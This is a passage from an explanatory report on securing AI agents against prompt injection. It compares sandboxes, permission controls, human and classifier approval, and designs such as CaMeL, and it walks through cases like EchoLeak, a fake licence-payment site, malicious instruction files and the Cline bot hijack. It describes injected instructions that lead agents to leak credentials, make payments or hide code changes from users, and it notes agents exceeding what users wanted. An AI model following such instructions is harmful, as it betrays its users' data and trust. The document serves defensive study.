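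### The harms a sandbox reduces

A sandbox protects the host from damage. An agent that can write only to its workspace can't delete the user's other documents or change system settings, and an agent running in the cloud can't access the user's computer unless someone connects the two.

A sandbox can also prevent theft of files outside the workspace, by hiding them from the agent or by giving the agent no way to send them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* combines both methods. It recommends that developers who build their own agents use isolated computers such as virtual machines, separate environments for users who must not share data, and connections only to approved addresses.

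Attackers often want persistence, which means their code keeps running or starts again after the agent's task is over. Claude Code and Codex both make this harder by protecting certain files inside the workspace. In Codex, the agent's commands can't change the folders for Codex's settings or the project's Git folder, which holds the version history and can hold scripts that run automatically. A disposable environment goes further because deleting it removes everything that isn't saved elsewhere.

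Network limits also make it harder for an attack to spread to other machines. When Codex users turn on network access with OpenAI's filtering proxy, the proxy still blocks addresses on the user's own computer and private network by default. Claude Code's proxy blocks hostnames that point to the user's own machine, but it lets commands connect to a company's internal server if the user has approved its name. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox also helps, since an attacker can't use them to log in elsewhere.

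A sandbox around the agent's commands would not stop four of CAISI's five attacker tasks described earlier, including stealing the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. Those four use the agent's email tool, and one of them also uses its access to the user's cloud files. Only the remaining task, running a malicious program, needs the command line.

### Has anyone measured the benefit?

No published experiment appears to have run the same attacks on the same agent with and without a sandbox and compared the harm. The argument for sandboxes rests mainly on how operating systems work and on developers' experience.

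In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. This was a direct injection, because the instruction came through the user. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

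Anthropic doesn't report running the prompt again with those limits in place. Its conclusion is still reasonable, because a blocked connection fails whatever the model does. The exercise doesn't show whether an ordinary user would have had the right limits. Someone who had only turned on Claude Code's sandbox would have depended entirely on the network limit.

The missing evidence is therefore more about how people use sandboxes than about whether the individual limits work. It is easy to check that a sandboxed command can't write outside the workspace, but much harder to predict how often people will approve an unfamiliar address, exempt a troublesome program from the sandbox or keep passwords in the project folder. An experiment could measure this by giving developers the same agent with no sandbox, the default one or a strict one, and planting the same attacks in their projects.

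### What isolation costs

Sandboxes stop some ordinary tools from working. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to an approved address, because they don't use the proxy. Google warns that programs with graphical windows may not work in Gemini CLI's sandboxes. Anthropic's usual remedy is to let the incompatible program run outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access, so a broad exception can remove much of the protection.

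Some people turn the sandbox off. DeepakNess disabled the one in Antigravity because it kept prompting him to run the same command to change a folder's ownership. A post on Google's forum, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, reports that the same sandbox blocked any files that Git was set to ignore, which typically include the packages the project needs to run. Two complaints don't show how common such problems are, and Google may have fixed them since.

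How much setup a sandbox needs depends on the operating system. Claude Code's sandbox works immediately on macOS, but Linux users have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a security profile. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows. Codex has a sandbox that works directly on Windows. A company can prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox, but then anyone who runs it directly on Windows can't use it.

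An agent without internet access also can't install a package if it discovers halfway through a job that it needs one. The setup phase in Codex's cloud version helps only if the developer knows in advance what the agent will need. Otherwise the developer has to stop and add the package, or allow network access and accept more risk.

Virtual machines can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic first ran all of Cowork inside one, and the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It later moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic says this barely affected security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the code can reach.

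The isolation that contains an agent can also hide it from a company's security staff. Many companies use software to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack, but that software couldn't detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export logs of what the agent did, although Anthropic acknowledges that reading them afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring.

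## What do permission controls add to a sandbox?

Unlike a sandbox, permission controls limit what an agent can do with the accounts and tools it needs for its job. Suppose a company runs an email assistant in a virtual machine that can contact only the mail service. A hijacked assistant can't read the files on anyone's laptop, but it can still forward the finance director's mail to a stranger, because the forwarded message leaves by the same connection as an ordinary reply. A permission control can stop that message because it restricts actions based on which tool the agent calls, whose data it uses and who receives the result.

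A permission control has to work outside the model. If the prompt forbids the agent to send mail, the model may still follow an attacker's instruction to send it. But the harness can refuse to run the mail call, and the mail service can reject it if the agent's credential doesn't allow sending.

### Least privilege

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its job requires. An agent that helps someone answer mail needs to read messages and write drafts. It doesn't need to send, delete or mark anything, so the developer leaves those tools out. If an email then tells the agent to send a security code to a stranger, the agent can at most write a draft, and the code stays in the mailbox unless the user sends it.

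Drafts can also leak information. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes an attack in which a hostile email gets the assistant to look up confidential information and hide it in a draft reply, using characters that don't appear on screen. A user who read the draft and saw nothing wrong would then send the information to the attacker.

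Many agents have to send messages or spend money, so developers need limits narrower than a ban. They could let an agent write only to the user's colleagues, which would keep it from mailing stolen data directly to an outsider. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could still use the agent to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert.

An agent can leak data even by emailing its own user. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain images that loaded from outside websites, so when the user opened an email, an attacker could receive data, including links for downloading the user's files.

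Spending limits should cap the total as well as each payment. An agent that may spend £50 at a time can still lose £5,000 in a hundred payments. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that anyone who steals them can't do much damage.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen token. They don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the token during the task, so the token should also cover only the files or accounts that the task involves.

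Agents often use their user's credentials, or credentials that several programs share. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* points out that nobody can then tell what acted, for whom and with what authority. If an agent has its own identity, a company can give it fewer rights than its user, trace its actions in the logs and cut off its access without locking the user out. The agent is still just as easy to hijack, but the company can find out sooner what happened and stop the agent.

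### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

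The ability to send data out is usually the easiest capability to remove, but it is also easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image or show the user a link to click can pass data to an attacker, even if it has no email tool. Willison is particularly worried about people who combine tools from different sources themselves, because no single vendor can check the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea beyond theft. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

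- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file or booking a flight. According to Meta, an agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run on its own and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

The table applies both rules to three agents. The mail sorter can't send messages or load anything from the internet.

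| Agent | Untrusted content | Private data | Can send data out | Can change state | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant that reads and sends mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete | Needs supervision |
| Mail sorter that reads, marks and deletes mail | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Incomplete | Needs supervision |
| Web researcher that fills in forms but has no accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | May run alone |

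The email assistant has every property on both lists. Meta suggests three ways to make such an agent safer. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any real private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first option depends on knowing who really wrote a message. The attacker in the deadline example spoofed the sender, and a trusted friend can unknowingly forward a hostile email.

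The mail sorter can't leak anything, but an attacker could still use it to hide or delete the deadline email. The trifecta leaves out this harm, but the Rule of Two covers it because marking and deleting both change the mailbox.

The web researcher closely follows one of Meta's examples of an acceptable design, a browsing agent in a sandbox with no saved logins. But a hostile page could still make it submit abusive messages or false reports through forms on other websites. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the Rule of Two as the best practical advice available, but objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. He recognized that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

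Neither rule deals with misleading answers. If the developer took away the mail sorter's power to mark and delete, the sorter would satisfy both rules but could still leave the deadline out of its summary. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious harms that its rule doesn't address.

An agent can also change which properties it has partway through a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that researches something on the internet, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any hostile text from the first stage is still in the prompt. If the agent could go back online, it could send out what it had read in the internal systems.

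OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests that could carry private data to an attacker. Willison approves because fixed rules, not a model's judgment, enforce the restriction. OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers. The mode also removes some useful functions, and OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

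Fixed rules can still have gaps. Anthropic let Claude's web-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, so that an injected instruction couldn't make Claude open a new address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed this gap.

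### When a person approves

Human approval works best when a person has only a few actions to review and sees each final action in a form they can judge. Checking the recipient and wording of one email on a computer takes a few seconds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the same check is much harder through a voice assistant. Shell commands are harder still, because most people can't tell what they do and an attacker can make a harmful one look innocuous.

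By default, Claude Code long asked users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve almost all commands if almost all of them were harmless, so these rates don't prove that people approve without reading.

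Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they pay more attention to a rare decision about the whole task. However, someone might reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the difference between 39% and 3% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. During each session, a research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 (13.6%) refused.

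Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since testers approved more than four in five of these commands even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have cared less than usual because the code wasn't theirs and the test environment held nothing they could lose. People protecting their own files might do better, though the experiment gives little reason to rely on that.

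Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the control off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts. A company that relies on its staff to review each command may therefore have no review.

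### When a second model approves

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model decides whether each risky action may go ahead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March, and in August auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

Auto mode first scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. If Claude then requests an action that only reads or searches files, or that edits files inside the project, the harness runs it without further review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only if the quick answer is to block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

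Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. The classifier doesn't receive web pages, files or Claude's own explanations, so neither an attacker's text nor a hijacked Claude's argument that an action is safe reaches it directly. If Claude tries to post a password file to an unknown website, the classifier can block this without any information about the hostile document that prompted it. An attacker can still influence the classifier indirectly, because a hijacked agent can copy the attacker's words into a tool call.

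Auto mode blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands (89.6%). People might add more protection if they saw only a few prompts, but under these conditions they added almost none.

The results depend heavily on how obvious the danger is. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean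 up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared version history.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse miss rate, 81% in a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. Some harmful actions got through as edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use, and people could reasonably disagree about some of the correct answers. But an attacker can also choose an ambiguous action over an obviously harmful one.

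Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test injected instructions in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Agent | Without approval checks | With a second model approving |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero, which has attracted the most attention, is weak evidence of how well the second model works. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, so auto mode had hardly anything to stop. The Codex figures are more informative, because OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds but still let some through. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current version may do better.

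Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve one action after another. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed, and he wants independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any classifier could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

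When a classifier approves commands instead of people, an attack that gets past it once will also probably work on many other users, because the classifier makes much the same decision for everyone. Human decisions vary more, since one tired user may approve a command that a colleague would refuse.

### CaMeL and simpler designs

Another approach is to have a model plan its actions before anything hostile can reach it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they describe designs that give up some flexibility.

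CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, is the most elaborate of these. Willison called the paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* from Google DeepMind, the first promising step after two and a half years of little progress. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, whose address she gives:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has the entries formatted and emails the result to that address.
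2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the calendar entries and records that they came from the calendar, where outsiders can add text by sending invitations.
3. A second model formats the entries. It has no tools, so if an entry contains an injected instruction, the worst it can do is return bad text. The interpreter keeps a record that this text came from the calendar.
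4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the text and the address against a policy. The policy might allow calendar data to go to an address the user typed, but not to one that came from a calendar entry.

The model that wrote the program never read the calendar, so an instruction injected there can't add a step to the program, even if it completely fools the second model. Adversarial training and classifiers can't provide a similar guarantee, because they only make a model less likely to obey an injection.

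The records of where each value came from also protect against leaks that a fixed plan would allow. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer an email using information from her recent messages. Sending a reply is part of the plan, so an injection could put confidential material into the reply without changing the plan. The interpreter can use the records to tell that part of the reply came from a confidential message and refuse to send the reply to an outsider.

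The guarantee doesn't cover some attacks. An injection in the calendar can still make the schedule wrong, and the boss will receive that schedule from a trusted employee. If the user pastes hostile text into her own request, the planning model will read it. The protection also depends on a policy that someone has to write. A loose policy will let data out, while a strict one will block legitimate work or require more approvals from the user, which has the problems described above.

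Developers can get part of this protection from simpler designs. The table gives five that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger a listed action, if hostile text gets into the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
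| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for that document |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and stores its output where the first can't see it | Falsify the stored text |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, before the deletion |

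The action selector is the safest against hostile documents because the model never reads any, but it can do little more than match a request in ordinary language to an action on a fixed list. Map-reduce suits jobs that consist of many small judgements. If an agent has to find invoices and email them to the accounts department, instructions in a hostile file can get that file counted as an invoice, but they can't make the agent collect other files.

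A fixed plan protects less if the planned tools are powerful. Even if an assistant commits to only finding and moving files, an injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. Planning ahead also fails when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. A coding agent can't decide how to fix a bug before it has read the code, and a database agent that never sees the results of its query can't tell whether they answer the question.

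These designs therefore work best for narrow, predictable jobs such as handling email, where the contents of a message seldom need to determine which tools the assistant uses. For an agent that has to explore, developers still have to rely mainly on the trifecta or the Rule of Two to decide what access to give it.

### Official guidance

The US government has begun work on standards for agent permissions but hasn't finished them. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to help people adopt agents with confidence, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research on security tests and on how agents prove their identity. The initiative doesn't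 specify which permissions developers should grant.

CAISI had already asked the public for advice in January. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI's questions covered security threats, ways to test agents, and whether organisations can monitor or restrict the environments agents run in.

More detailed work on permissions comes from another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). A draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. In its call for comments on the draft, NIST asked how to identify agents, authorise and audit their actions, and limit prompt injection. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows that the centre has published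 a summary of the replies and is still taking comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

The project produced more specific advice on October 27, 2026, when NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, according to Biometric Update. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should step in when the stakes are high. The system should also decide, independently of the agent's own choices, what the agent may do, and keep a log the agent can't alter. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and concedes that standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

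Eleven days earlier, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, had published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, among the developers of the practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and strict lists of allowed network addresses.

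These practices are mainly for organisations that train or test advanced agents, and they focus on agents that misbehave without anyone telling them to. The agencies treat harm caused by an injected instruction as instructed, so it falls outside their definition of a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this definition. He also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but his objection about monitoring is sound for hijacking. When a hijacked agent uses a valid token, the logs of the service that accepted it may be the only record the agent couldn't have changed.

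## Which risks remain when an agent is sandboxed?

A sandboxed agent can still do harm with anything it needs for its job. An attacker who can't reach the user's saved keys can instead target the payment tool, the mail service or the code the agent is writing, or make the agent give a wrong answer. Permission controls and human checks deal with some of these harms, but limiting the agent's access can't correct a wrong answer.

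### Harmful use of a permitted tool

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a website that posed as documentation for a software library. According to its report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the site's operators used text hidden from human visitors to tell AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and offered ways to pay for it. The operators also filled the page with search terms, which made agents looking for the library more likely to find it.

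Zscaler's researchers built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it on 26 models. The agent had no spending limit, but no real money was involved. Four models made the payment: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tested each model, so some of the other 22 might pay on another run.

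A sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't prevent the payment, because a payment tool has to reach a service outside the sandbox to work. Permission controls would have stopped all four payments if they had let the agent pay only sellers its user had approved, or had given it no budget for a coding job. Asking a person to approve each payment is less reliable here, because three dollars for a licence looks ordinary and the site shows human developers the same payment options.

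### Data leaving through an allowed service

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's mail and files. It let an outsider steal confidential data by sending a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the findings of Aim Security, the company that discovered the flaw.

The attacker's email looked like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the email's instruction to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the address and the details in it out of the company. The user didn't have to click anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

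Microsoft limited which addresses the software could load images from. But one permitted service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch pages from other addresses on request, and so passed the data to the attacker. Anyone who writes a list of allowed addresses therefore has to check where each service on it can connect.

Closing that one route would have stopped this version of the attack. Keeping outsiders' email out of any prompt containing internal files would have stopped it earlier and more reliably, but Copilot's answers would then miss relevant mail. Reddy and Gujral recommend such a separation, and also labels marking outside text as something the model should not obey. The labels are much weaker protection, since adaptive attacks can get past spotlighting, a similar method. Human approval wouldn't have helped, because Copilot only wrote a reply and took no separate action that someone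 could approve.

### Corrupted work

A sandbox can't stop a coding agent from writing bad code in the project it's working on, and the harm comes later, when someone runs that code outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA demonstrated this with Codex. A malicious library that the project relied on planted instructions telling the agent to add a five-minute delay to programs and leave the change out of its summaries. An attacker could use the same method to request something more harmful, such as a security flaw. The attacker must first get a malicious library into the project, and such a library can already do damage without an agent. But using the agent helps the attacker because the added code appears to be the agent's own work and stays in the project after someone removes the library.

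The software firm CodingEagles reports in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious package hijacked its coding agent and spread harmful code across at least eight projects. The firm links the package to a North Korean campaign. This is the victim's own account, and malicious packages can spread without agents, so it is hard to tell how much the injection contributed.

Permission controls help a little with corrupted work. If an agent can propose changes but not publish them, a reviewer has a chance to catch the problem. The reviewer has to read the changed code, since the agent may have left the change out of its summary. Someone reading the code would probably have questioned an unexplained five-minute delay. A subtle flaw in a long change is much easier to miss, and automated tests will find it only if someone has written a test for that kind of flaw.

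### Instructions stored in memory or project files

An injected instruction does more damage if the agent saves it, because it can then affect later sessions. Coding agents load certain files, often named AGENTS.md, as standing instructions for a project.

The attack described earlier, which Forever Security reported in October 2026, came from an AGENTS.md file disguised as engineering notes in a customer's Downloads folder. TechRadar reports that the researchers couldn't determine how the file got there. They assume a browser saved it from a compromised website, since a website can place a file in that folder without the user's consent. They say they stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

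A strict network limit should have blocked both the download of the malicious package and the theft of the user's login tokens. But the instruction file would still have been there for the next session, which might have run with looser settings. A better control would be to have agents load an instruction file only after the user has approved it. Forever Security advises people not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to read unfamiliar instruction files first. It considers the agents to be working as designed and sees nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix. That seems too generous, because both companies could make their agents ask before following a new file.

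Attackers also write malicious skills, which are packaged instructions for agents. In *Beyond source code* (2026), Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, who work on security at Google, describe one that contained instructions to send out passwords and keys as "maintenance" and not to mention it to the user. The file circulated for nearly two months without any scanner flagging it. Scanners mostly look for known patterns in code, and the file was written in plain English. The two have received more risky or malicious skill files since the start of 2026, but they caution that not all of them were necessarily harmful. They recommend reviewing such files before they enter a shared project and giving coding agents as little access as possible.

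An assistant's memory can hold planted instructions too. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button sends an assistant a request for a summary, which may also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

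These prompts reach the assistant as if the user had written them, so training a model to prioritize users' instructions over those in web pages wouldn't help. A sandbox doesn't help either if the assistant's memory is stored outside it. The assistant could show the user each new memory and save it only if they approve, which would work as long as they read it.

### Flaws and wrong settings in the isolation

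A sandbox can expose too much even when it has no flaw and works as configured. Backslash Security, which sells protection for software development, tested Codex in the mode that restricts writing to the workspace. A hostile instruction file in a project got the agent to read cloud keys and a software publishing token, both stored outside the project.

Codex's commands have no network access by default, so an attacker who got the agent to read a key would still need a connection the user had approved, or some other way to get the key out. It is safer to block the agent from reading the folders that contain keys, or to keep real credentials out of its environment altogether.

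A settings file can also change where the agent sends its requests. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found two that made Claude Code send them to an outside company's server instead of Anthropic's. Whoever ran the server could have read the user's code and prompts, and might have sent back instructions. Limits on the agent's commands don't prevent this, because the harness sends these requests. An organization could prevent it by setting the server address centrally so that project files can't change it.

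Permission controls also have flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. The agent didn't check whether a click that started one of its built-in tasks came from the user, so another browser extension could start a task that read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, the task ran silently. The attack required no injected text, so even a model that ignored every injection would have been exposed.

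In 2026, agents from several developers also reached outside systems during tests with no injected instruction, so isolation has to block actions an agent takes on its own as well as those an attacker causes.

### False or slanted content

The second website in Zscaler's July report impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Hidden text described the fake site as the authoritative one and included an instruction for models to rank it first. The researchers again tested 26 models, this time without a payment tool, and asked them which sites were trustworthy.

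GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web pages but the official address was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given nothing else to read. When the researchers included the real site, no model accepted the fake one. A reliable source was therefore enough to correct the answer in this test. Restricting tools or addresses would not have corrected it, because the agent only has to give its user the wrong link. The user may then log in to the fake site from an ordinary browser, outside any sandbox.

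No sandbox removes a slant that a model learned in training rather than from an attacker. The user can check important claims against independent sources or use a different model.

### Attacks seen outside tests

Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim. EchoLeak is sometimes called a real-world attack because it worked on a product that companies were using. Like the attacks by NVIDIA, Backslash Security and Manifold Security, however, it was a researchers' demonstration, which shows that an attack can work but doesn't establish that criminals use it.

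Google also searched for injections that other people had left on the web, using a public archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its staff looked for common phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found many pranks, attempts to promote a business, and requests that AI agents stay away. A few pages tried to steal data, and some told agents to delete every file on the user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments by individual website owners, and few used the more advanced methods that researchers had published.

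Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32%. Google doesn't give the totals, so the rise could mean only a few dozen more pages. The search also missed most social media and couldn't cover private email, where an attacker can choose the victim. Ordinary file limits would have protected the user's other documents from pages with instructions to delete files. Network limits could have stopped many of the thefts, but only better sources or a more careful model would have dealt with the promotions.

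*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports a similar search of 1.2 billion web addresses, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The websites' own operators had written about 80% of these injections. In a slightly larger collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one told a model to return random numbers. Many site owners were trying to protect their content or detect bots, not to turn an agent against its user. The search relied on a list of known phrases, so it would have missed attackers who avoided them.

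The two websites that Zscaler found were more clearly criminal, but Zscaler didn't report that any real agent had paid. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but the payments were larger than the site requested and possibly came from earlier attacks. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) nevertheless lists financial losses, in a summary marked as AI-generated. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) correctly attributes the results to Zscaler's own sandboxed tests. The October AGENTS.md case also counts as an attempt, since the company that reported it says it prevented meaningful damage.

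The best-documented case of actual harm involves Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports submitted on GitHub. On February 9, 2026, the researcher Adnan Khan published a way to hijack the bot. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says he tested it only on a copy of the project. On February 17, someone used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for.

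*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to an instruction injected into the title of a GitHub issue. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports, citing a security blog, that the bot followed the instruction, which led to the theft of the credential. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026), and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

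The download count can overstate the number of compromised machines, since one person or automated system can download a program many times. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the release contained no malicious code. The confirmed harm is therefore the installation of unwanted software, but an attacker with the same access could have installed something much worse.

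Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the attack. *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an analysis by the security vendor SafeDep, reports that the bot had broad access to tools and that any GitHub user could trigger it. A bot that sorts reports needs to read and label them, but it doesn't need to run commands. Cline's developers also missed a later chance to stop the attack. *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw* reports that they had removed the vulnerable bot but hadn't cancelled the exposed credential.

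A sandbox might not have been enough to stop the attack. According to one report listed by the AI Incident Database, the attacker may have tampered with a cache, a store of files that separate automated jobs can share. If so, running the bot in a fresh environment each time wouldn't have helped unless the cache was separate too.

More attacks may follow, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for them. So far, the public record contains many demonstrations, thousands of crude attempts and very few confirmed victims. It would not include hijackings that nobody noticed, and attackers often design their attacks to go unnoticed.

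### Which control helps with which risk?

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above and the tests in earlier sections. "Reduces" means the control should stop most attacks of that kind if set up well. "Partly reduces" means it stops some attacks or makes them harder, and "leaves" means it makes little or no difference. "Model robustness" means the model's resistance to injected instructions.

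| Risk | Model robustness | Sandbox | Permissions | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or damage outside the workspace | Partly reduces | Reduces | Partly reduces | Partly reduces |
| Harmful use of a permitted tool | Partly reduces | Leaves | Reduces | Partly reduces |
| Data leaving through an allowed service | Partly reduces | Partly reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| Corrupted work | Partly reduces | Leaves | Partly reduces | Partly reduces |
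| Instructions stored in memory or project files | Partly reduces | Partly reduces | Partly reduces | Partly reduces |
| Flaws or wrong settings in the isolation | Partly reduces | Leaves | Partly reduces | Partly reduces |
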